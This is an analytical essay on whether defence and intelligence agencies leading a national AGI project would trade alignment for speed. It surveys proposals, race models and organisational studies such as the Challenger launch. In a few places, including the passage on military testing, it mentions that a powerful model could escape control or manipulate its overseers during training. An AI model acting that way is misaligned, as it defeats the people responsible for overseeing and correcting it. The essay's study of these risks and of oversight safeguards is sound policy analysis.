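# Would security agencies put speed before alignment in a race to AGI?

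## The proposals and what is in dispute

Private companies, most of them American, lead the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Since 2024, several forecasters and one commission of the US Congress have argued that the work will or should pass to the state. That would probably give a large role to the security agencies (the defence department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies). People disagree about what those agencies would do if making the system safe took longer than making it capable. The evidence is indirect because, as far as outsiders know, no security agency has trained an AGI.

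Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than its overseers or nobody is watching it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that scientists have little consensus on how hard this will be. She adds that developers may not be able to learn by trial and error, since losing control of a system more powerful than people would be irreversible. The "alignment tax" is the field's term for the time, computing power or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer.

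In November 2026, Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, from November to January, to tighten security and improve alignment, and longer if it was still not satisfied. Amodei called the cost substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

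How much of this delay counts as alignment tax is uncertain. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the postponement. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus in October had attributed the delay to the need to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Six weeks is also not an agreed estimate of the time alignment needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If the alignment tax is a matter of weeks, a project with a modest lead can accept the delay and still finish first. If it is a matter of years, no lead now in sight would be long enough, and a government would have to accept the danger, fall behind or come to terms with its rival.

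### What a national project could look like

A national project is an effort to build AGI that a government owns, directs or controls through contracts. The most extreme version is full state control, in which the government takes over the laboratories and decides what they train. Ackerman (2026) calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not keep a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction. He wants to protect the public, so supporting nationalization does not necessarily mean wanting faster development.

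A government could also come close to full control without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel firms to accept contracts for national defence and steer scarce supplies. If the government took up most of the computing power, it might in effect stop everyone else's largest training runs. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without involving Congress or the courts.

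Under a defence-contractor relationship, the companies would keep their owners and staff, while the government would set the requirements and pay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected something like this in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* is the best-known forecast of a national project. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by 2030. He thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that included the large cloud companies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

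Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, though he also argues at length that no other option is sane. He thinks companies cannot keep a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing their model weights, and that once the weights are stolen, a developer's own precautions no longer matter. He also objects to letting a chief executive control a decisive military technology. He fears that competing start-ups would race through the most dangerous period, when they should use part of their lead to work on safety problems. Using their lead this way would require them to coordinate, which a merged project would do from the start.

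He also imagines a decision that is central to the dispute. Measurements of alignment look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner does not say what the project should do, and he admits he is not confident that a government would handle it competently. This leaves a gap in his argument from safety, because a single chain of command makes it possible to use a lead for alignment work but gives the commander no reason to do so. In his example, the pressure to carry on comes from the intelligence services themselves.

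The same idea reached Congress in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. All twelve members approved the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure concerns testing or alignment, and the recommendation leaves open which department would be in charge.

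Proponents of a competing forecast, soft nationalization, consider a single consolidated Project unlikely. The industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and the biggest companies have built their AI laboratories into the rest of their business. A takeover would meet heavy legal and political resistance, and the government can get most of what it wants through less drastic measures. It might begin by requiring reports and contracting for particular systems, then station officials inside the companies, and later require its approval before any large training run. In a crisis it might take board seats or fold whole teams into a federal agency. These steps would lead from regulation toward nationalization with no clear line between the two.

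An official who can approve a training run can also delay it, so gradual control does not by itself favour speed. But proponents of this forecast expect the US government to refuse to slow the development of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) unless an international agreement also binds China. The Commission describes a government with much the same position.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a national effort but reject the Commission's model for it. Both know the security state from inside, Chessen as a former US diplomat and Martell as the defence department's first Chief Digital and AI Officer. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, or some $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was secret,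 military-led and aimed at one weapon, whereas civilians ran Apollo in public and it produced technology with many uses.

Their argument is partly about trust. Nuclear power, by their count, has killed eleven people in the United States in seventy years, yet it lost public confidence because people associated it with the bomb. They also doubt that the United States would beat China in a contest of giant construction projects, because they consider China better at building power stations and data centres. Their programme would pay for safety research and for diplomacy to avoid a militarized race. But it would still aim for American AI dominance, and Apollo was itself a race against a rival, with a deadline set by the president. Civilian leadership would let more people scrutinize the work, but it would not necessarily relax the schedule.

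Some critics reject all of these proposals. Adam Thierer sees them as a repeat of the demands for political control that every major technology eventually attracts (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, R Street Institute, 2026). Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026).

### Whether one exists today

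As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known national project to build AGI. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, sounds most like one. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But it is a task force that coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to write a report. It will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

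Its stated purpose is to keep the country in the lead. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, quotes Clayton as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies have meanwhile sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models because of the security risks. These two facts could support either answer to whether such agencies would put speed before alignment, but neither is yet a record of how they behave.

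Other ties between the state and the companies are looser still, so even soft nationalization has not got far. In June Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported. Several developers have pledged computing power worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, according to Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Neither arrangement lets an official decide what a company trains next. The companies also signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, but two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios report republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

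Nobody outside government can rule out a secret AGI project. Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness that the Manhattan Project went ahead without most of Congress knowing. An AGI project would probably be harder to hide, because a few closely watched companies now have the chips and researchers it would need.

### The three claims at issue

Critics of a security-led project argue that an agency whose mission is to outpace adversaries will tend to count a delay as a gain for the other side, and will find it easier to measure a rival's progress than its own system's alignment. The Commission's phrase about "racing to and acquiring" AGI shows how easily the goal becomes beating a rival. Supporters reply that a security agency has its own reasons to fear a system it cannot control, and that a government that had merged the domestic competitors would face fewer rivals than any company does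 now. Whether such a project would put speed first then depends largely on how close the foreign competitor is, or seems to be.

Critics also claim that secrecy blocks the review that alignment needs. Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance, and compartmentalization restricts it further, to cleared people who need it for their own task. When no test of alignment is generally accepted, researchers depend on others to find their mistakes, and both practices let fewer people look. Aschenbrenner would reply that a project cannot be safe if it cannot keep its weights from China. The two positions are partly compatible, because a project could keep its weights secret and still publish its methods for testing alignment, or at least show them to cleared outsiders. Critics doubt that a security agency would share those methods.

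Defenders of state control argue that public bodies are more cautious than companies. Defence departments formally test whether systems work and are safe to use, and their officials answer to courts and legislatures, while companies answer to investors. Companies have recently added evidence for this view by asking for laws to slow them down, as Ya Libnan's reprint describes. Yet Anthropic delayed a training run without any law requiring it to. A security agency could also be slower than a company without spending any of the extra time on alignment.

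All three claims could be true together. An agency might test a finished system very carefully and still refuse to let a rival reach AGI first.

### What would count as putting speed first

Nearly every organisation in this field says it values safety, so such statements are little evidence of its priorities. A project puts speed before alignment if it usually keeps to its schedule when the two conflict. Four signs would show this, and most correspond to safeguards that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a government project.

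One proposal would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. If only the official responsible for the deadline can do so, the people who see a problem first have no way to act on it.

It also matters who can waive a safety gate, a check that a system must pass before work on it may continue or anyone may use it. If the programme's own manager can waive the gate, it is only advisory. Hastings-Woodhouse wants developers to make a positive case for safety at each checkpoint to a board of technical experts, with power from Congress to refuse approval.

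The share of staff and computing power that goes to safety is the closest thing to a numerical measure of whether a project puts speed before alignment. Nobody has established what that share should be, though, and a secret project could withhold its figures. Changes in the share would be more informative than its level, especially a cut made just after news of a rival's progress.

The last issue is the treatment of people who object. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a stand-in to argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous. She would also extend whistleblower protection to people who reasonably believe that disclosure makes a catastrophe less likely. The later careers of people who spoke up are better evidence of how objectors are treated than the existence of a procedure.

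The signs can conflict, as Anthropic's delay shows. The company stopped its own schedule, which counts in its favour. But, as Tech Trenches objects, it alone decides when the work is good enough to resume, so no outsider could stop it from waiving that standard.

The same signs are hard to apply to security agencies because, at present, they mostly buy AI from companies. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes passages from the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy that order an "AI-first" force and refer to an "AI arms race". The strategy is more informative about military adoption than about building AGI. When an agency buys a model, the company has already made the main decisions about alignment. The agency chooses how to test the product, what to use it for and which contract terms to insist on. If it trained an AGI itself, it would also decide whether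 to begin the next training run while the results of the last one were still in doubt.

Purchases can therefore reveal an agency's habits, such as how readily it waives a test or how it treats a supplier that objects. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle a training run. Military testing is meant to catch faults before a system reaches the field, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model could escape control or manipulate its overseers during training, before any such testing began. An agency with an excellent record of testing what it buys might still have no checkpoint during training, when an AGI project would need one.

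## What mathematical models of a race predict

Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of competitors who must choose between speed and safety. None of the models includes a defence department. The competitors differ only in a few quantities, such as how capable they are, how much they would mind losing and what they know about each other. Applying the models to security agencies means working out which of these quantities would change if an agency replaced a company.

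### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

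A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

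Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. If µ is 4, one point rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, it nearly always could.

In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. On the other side, it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams goes up. If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases safety cannot exceed 1. These probabilities of disaster follow from the paper's formulas:

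| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because having more teams then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely.

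*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and also finds that more competitors raise the risk. When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the expected harm from reaching AGI outweighs the expected benefit. A disaster would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

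Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous or safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, while a strong team expects to win anyway. With two teams, a weak one can win only if the other is weak too, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². When everyone knows everything, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind, and the chance of a close second falls only as 1/µ. This explains the gap between 8 and 23 per cent in the third row. In the last row, where enmity is low and the teams differ little, full information is safer than partial information.

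### How careful a leader can be

The case of two teams with full information is the most useful one here, and it needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

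The leader can raise its safety to the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, before the follower would gain by reducing its own safety. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety can be only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same lead, reducing enmity to 0.5 allows safety of 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe.

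The follower's choices at an enmity of 0.5 show why the limit holds. If the leader chose safety of 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 either way and have no reason to try to win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression for the leading team's safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model, in which the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to.

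Both sides would do better if both could bind themselves to complete safety, but neither can safely do so alone. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both were completely safe, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5.

### What changes when an agency replaces a company

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation does not depend on this. The follower's enmity sets the leader's limit, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. A leader with several rivals is limited by the one with the lowest ratio of Δ to e.

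By Amodei's account, the leading American company has domestic rivals a few months behind it and Chinese rivals further back. Either group could limit the leader's caution, the domestic rivals because they are closer and the Chinese ones because the enmity is probably greater. Merging the American companies into a national project would remove the domestic limit, and using the Defense Production Act as Hastings-Woodhouse describes might do much the same. The foreign limit would remain, though the merger could change it.

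Putting AGI under a defence department could raise enmity in two ways. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are already rivals, or because the technology would make losing very damaging, and a defence department could add to both. A Chinese government might tolerate losing to a company that hopes to sell it something but regard losing to the Pentagon as a defeat. If the American project were behind, its enmity would matter instead of China's, and a security agency would probably have more of it than a company whose main fear is losing customers.

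The lead could change in either direction. Pooled resources might lengthen it, and a Chinese response might shorten it.

A state also bears more of the harm from a disaster than a company does, because a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's national income per head. The model can include this larger loss by giving a disaster a payoff of −d instead of 0. By the same algebra, the leader's limit then rises to Δ(1 + d)/e.

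The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the balance between these changes:

| Situation | Lead over the limiting rival | Rival's enmity | Rival's extra cost of disaster (d) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, limited by a domestic rival | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 60% |
| Merged project, foreign rival does not react | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| Rival's enmity rises | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 67% |
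| Enmity rises, pooling lengthens the lead | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 56% |
| Enmity rises, rival speeds up | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 78% |
| Enmity rises, longer lead, rival fears disaster more | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 33% |

A merger lowers the risk if the foreign rival does not react, but can raise it overall if the rival becomes more hostile or works faster.

The last column of inputs also describes the rival. An agency that knows exactly how far ahead it is already chooses as much safety as the follower allows, so its own fear of disaster does not change that limit. That fear matters when the agency is behind or unsure of its position. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, whatever the states know about each other, expected safety rises or stays the same when disasters become more damaging on average. They also find that a state that dreads disaster chooses less safety against a careless rival than against one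 that shares its fear.

A state's reasons for caution affect the outcome only if the agency in charge acts on them. Bueno de Mesquita's group found that a government project designed to put safety first could make private competitors more careful too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work. The models cannot show whether a security agency would run such a project.

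### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, challenges the idea that bearing the cost of a disaster makes anyone careful. In the model, which Tan first posted in December 2025, two players decide when to deploy AGI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the payoffs compactly. Let V be the value of the prize, S the loser's share of it, π the probability that the system is safe, D the cost of a disaster and I the cost of deploying. Then:

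- the leader gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- the follower gets SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player wants to go first once leading has a higher expected payoff than following. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, and the race begins once V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

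Suppose that deploying costs 1, the loser keeps a tenth of the prize, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. The players race once the prize is worth 2.5, whether a disaster costs 10 or 100. But racing makes sense only if the prize is above about 13 in the first case and about 113 in the second. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which the players race even though it doesn't make sense to. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a serious accident short of the worst, would not stop the race.

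This result differs from the formula Δ(1 + d)/e, in which a worse disaster allows more safety, because the two models make different assumptions about the danger of the follower winning. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower must take less care than the leader to win. Its victory therefore makes a disaster more likely, and a worse disaster gives it more reason not to overtake. In Tan's model, the chance of disaster is the same whichever player deploys, so the follower adds no danger by winning. The two results agree when the rivals are level, because the formula gives zero safety at Δ = 0 however large d is.

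A state's greater stake in avoiding disaster therefore helps most when one competitor has a clear lead, and least when the race is close. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. In Tan's view, their model describes governments deciding whether to start a race, while his describes governments already in one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the decision to start. In its model, states choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and self-interest can lead them to a moratorium. Much depends on the size of the winner's advantage, which varies in that model, while Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything.

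Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize. If the loser received 40 per cent of the prize in the example above, the race would start at 10 instead of 2.5. Courts could hold a company liable, and a contract could bind it to share its profits. Two governments would need a treaty for either remedy, and an agency whose purpose is national advantage might be reluctant to promise a rival part of the prize.

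### Secrecy, spying and trust

A security agency would also change what competitors know about each other's progress, because it would classify its own work and spy on its rivals while they spied on it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that secrecy could make a bitter race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on decisiveness, which is how reliably a small advantage in the score wins the race. At zero decisiveness, chance decides the winner, so nobody gains by cutting corners on safety. Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures and the remaining steps become clear.

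In one example with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, after which private knowledge is safer. Early in a race, openness lets a laggard see that it is too far behind to bother, but near the end it shows two close rivals how close they are. The worst combination would be a project that hid its work in the early years, then let a foreign intelligence service discover its progress once small leads had become decisive.

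Secrecy can also lead rivals to misjudge each other's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the race to build intercontinental missiles, in which the US Air Force believed around 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

The teams discussed so far make one choice and cannot revise it. Competitors who can watch each other and respond behave differently. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If the firms learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. The same can happen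 if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop.

These results are compatible with the finding that information can be dangerous. Learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, whereas learning that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop too. An agency that classifies everything hides both facts, although in principle it could reveal that a training run had ended without revealing its results. Better monitoring does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, quicker detection can tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.

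### One Western project and the race with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, applies the same considerations to a real merger without equations. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and treat its conclusions as tentative. They expect a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams within one project can compete with each other and regulation might restrain separate companies almost as well. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

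The note's argument about racing with China depends on the size of the American lead. Combining Western computing power should speed up American work and lengthen the lead, which would leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or put more effort into stealing the model weights. The combined Western project could also become less innovative and more bureaucratic.

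The objection most relevant to security agencies is political. If a government merged the companies to beat China, its leaders could find it harder to pause at the critical moment, even if the merger had lengthened their lead. The usual models leave this out because they treat the length of the lead and the willingness to use it for a pause as separate. A campaign for a national project might also need to stress the Chinese threat so much that it increased domestic hostility toward China before the project had made any progress.

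The best guess of Forethought's researchers is that a single project would intensify the race with China, but their note leaves open the possibility that it would ease the race instead, since nobody knows how strongly China would react. They think the project would probably do harm overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Somebody more worried about alignment would give more weight to any effect on racing.

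### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The best safety argument for going fast is that a country far enough ahead can stop without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner's case for a merged project depends on this argument, and the formula min(1, Δ/e) supports it, since a lead (Δ) as large as the rival's enmity (e) permits complete safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which a safety threshold representing the state of alignment research rises at a steady rate. The danger grows as the most capable system moves further above the threshold. In one possible equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance above it, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Aschenbrenner recommends using a lead in much the same way.

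The same paper also works out when two evenly matched competitors would both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. If racing at full speed would make both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, keeping pace reduces that growth by 10 percentage points a year. Keeping pace is then the better choice if racing carries a steady risk of disaster of more than 10 per cent a year. But at some levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so competitors who would do better by pacing can still end up racing. Pacing is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide what it has built.

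Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its own profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if competitors also cared about the losses to society. A state has more reason to care about those losses, which is a point in favour of a national project. But in this model, a system that has already moved beyond what its developers can make safe stays dangerous while they pause, so a leader who builds up a lead by racing far past that threshold has already taken much of the risk.

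A longer lead may not help against a very hostile rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that may use a technology before learning to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the formula min(1, Δ/e), a larger lead Δ never does harm, because a follower that falls behind gives up. But a state that regards losing as almost as bad as a catastrophe may prefer to gamble on using the technology before it is safe. A security agency's involvement would probably raise enmity, so the argument that a lead improves safety is weakest in the kind of race such an agency would be most likely to run.

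Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that the United States should not race at all. First, it might lose. Second, a race could start a war by pushing states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and by making them fear that the balance of power is about to shift. Third, people could lose control of the technology, in which case nobody would win. They see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. They recommend that the United States work on safety, both alone and with other countries.

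The basic model gives this view some support. A leader that wins with safety of Δ/e has an expected payoff of Δ/e. If it withdrew and the rival then built AGI with complete safety, its payoff would be 1 − e. With enmity (e) of 0.5 and a lead (Δ) of 0.2, winning is worth 0.4 and letting the rival build safely is worth 0.5, so the leader would do better to withdraw. With enmity of 0.9, withdrawing would be better only if the lead were smaller than 0.09. An agency that sees a rival's success as close to ruin will therefore almost never prefer to withdraw, even where a company with the same lead would.

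Supporters of racing would object that a rival left alone might not be careful. They also don't expect a negotiated solution. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner dismissing hopes of an international safety treaty as "fanciful". If he is right, a lead may be the only way to gain time. But the leader would then have to stop voluntarily, with no treaty to enforce its promise to do so.

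### What the models leave out

No one has measured Δ, e or µ for any real competitor. We cannot convert a six-month lead into a number on the model's scale, such as 0.3, so the percentages above show only whether a change raises or lowers the risk. Even that depends on how the model is set up, as the disagreement about large leads shows.

The basic model also assumes that safety work only slows a competitor down. RAND, an American research institute, suggests that skill at managing AI risks could itself be a strategic advantage if damaging incidents become common. An army also has little use for a system that disobeys it. To the extent that alignment work makes AI more useful, competitors gain less by neglecting it, and the models overstate the danger.

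A second simplification, which has the opposite effect, is that every team in the basic model knows its own s and therefore what risk it is taking. Developers of AGI would have no such number. Their position would be closer to Aschenbrenner's example of ambiguous alignment measurements, where a commander could choose speed while sincerely believing that the system was safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, since a follower's experiments can go wrong too. They find that this makes the race more dangerous overall, because each competitor benefits less from its own precautions. However, some of the weaker states take more care when states know only their own capability and enmity is below its maximum.

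In all these models, each competitor is a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. But a defence department has programme managers, testers, intelligence analysts and political superiors. Not all of them gain from finishing first, and they do not suffer equally if the system fails.

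## What theories of organisations predict

A security agency is made up of people who have separate jobs, know different things and answer to different superiors. Both critics and defenders of a military AGI project draw on the work of sociologists and political scientists who study such organisations. Critics take from it the idea that an agency's mission decides the hard cases, while defenders take the idea that officials fear blame more than delay and that soldiers distrust weapons they cannot control.

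### The argument from mission

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) drew on studies of the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency, schools, prisons and the post office. He found that each agency builds a culture around its critical tasks, the work its success depends on. For a security agency, that work is deterring or defeating adversaries.

The argument from mission starts with how an agency is funded and staffed. A legislature that funds an AGI project to stay ahead of China will ask whether the country is ahead. The agency will recruit people who care about staying ahead and promote those who help the country do so. By the time speed and safety conflict, most of the people in charge will hold their positions because they helped the project move faster.

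Falling behind a rival is also easier to see than misalignment. When an intelligence report shows that the rival has trained a better system, an official has to answer to the president for it.

Officials get little credit for caution. If a project spends three months on extra checks and nothing goes wrong, the delay is obvious, but nobody can tell whether the checks prevented anything. An official with an ambiguous test result must therefore weigh a certain delay against a harm that may never happen. The easiest course is to treat the result as a false alarm, and an official can do that in good faith.

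Direct evidence that security officials think this way is thin. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, says there is "no doubt" that some military leaders, meeting in private, ask how to get AGI first rather than how to avoid its risks, but he cites no record of such a meeting. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026) describes similar reasoning in a student debate at Harvard. The team defending current American strategy argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk, and that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. The organisers had assigned the sides, so the debate illustrates the argument but is not evidence of what officials believe.

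### The Challenger launch

The best-documented case of engineers' doubts conflicting with a schedule comes from NASA, a civilian agency. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas escape.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had promised too much. The agency had projected 24 flights a year by 1990, though nine flights in 1985 had already strained its resources. UPI (1986) reported that the investigators thought past success had helped managers forget that the shuttle was still experimental. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), they also worried that NASA was downgrading its safety and quality-control work while the pressure to launch increased.

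On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA by teleconference that the cold might stop the seals from working. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?", as Donald Kettl recounts in *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Thiokol's management then reversed the advice, although its engineers still objected. The senior officials who gave the final order knew nothing of this, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known.

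Kettl uses Wilson's division of an agency into three levels to explain the failure at NASA. Operators do the basic work, managers stand between the operators and the politics, and executives protect the agency's budget and independence. At NASA, the operators' warning reached the managers but not the executives. In an AGI project, the operators would be the researchers who test the models, and the executives would be the people who brief the president.

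In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) writes that she had expected to find that NASA managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. After years studying more than 122,000 pages of NASA's records, she concluded instead that they had followed the rules and made a mistake.

The mistake developed over almost a decade. When a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. After the next safe flight, that decision became a precedent, so the following team started from a lower standard. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually comes to see departures from its own standards as normal.

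The space shuttle's early safe flights were weaker evidence of its safety than they seemed. It flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last mission, but a vehicle with a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without one.

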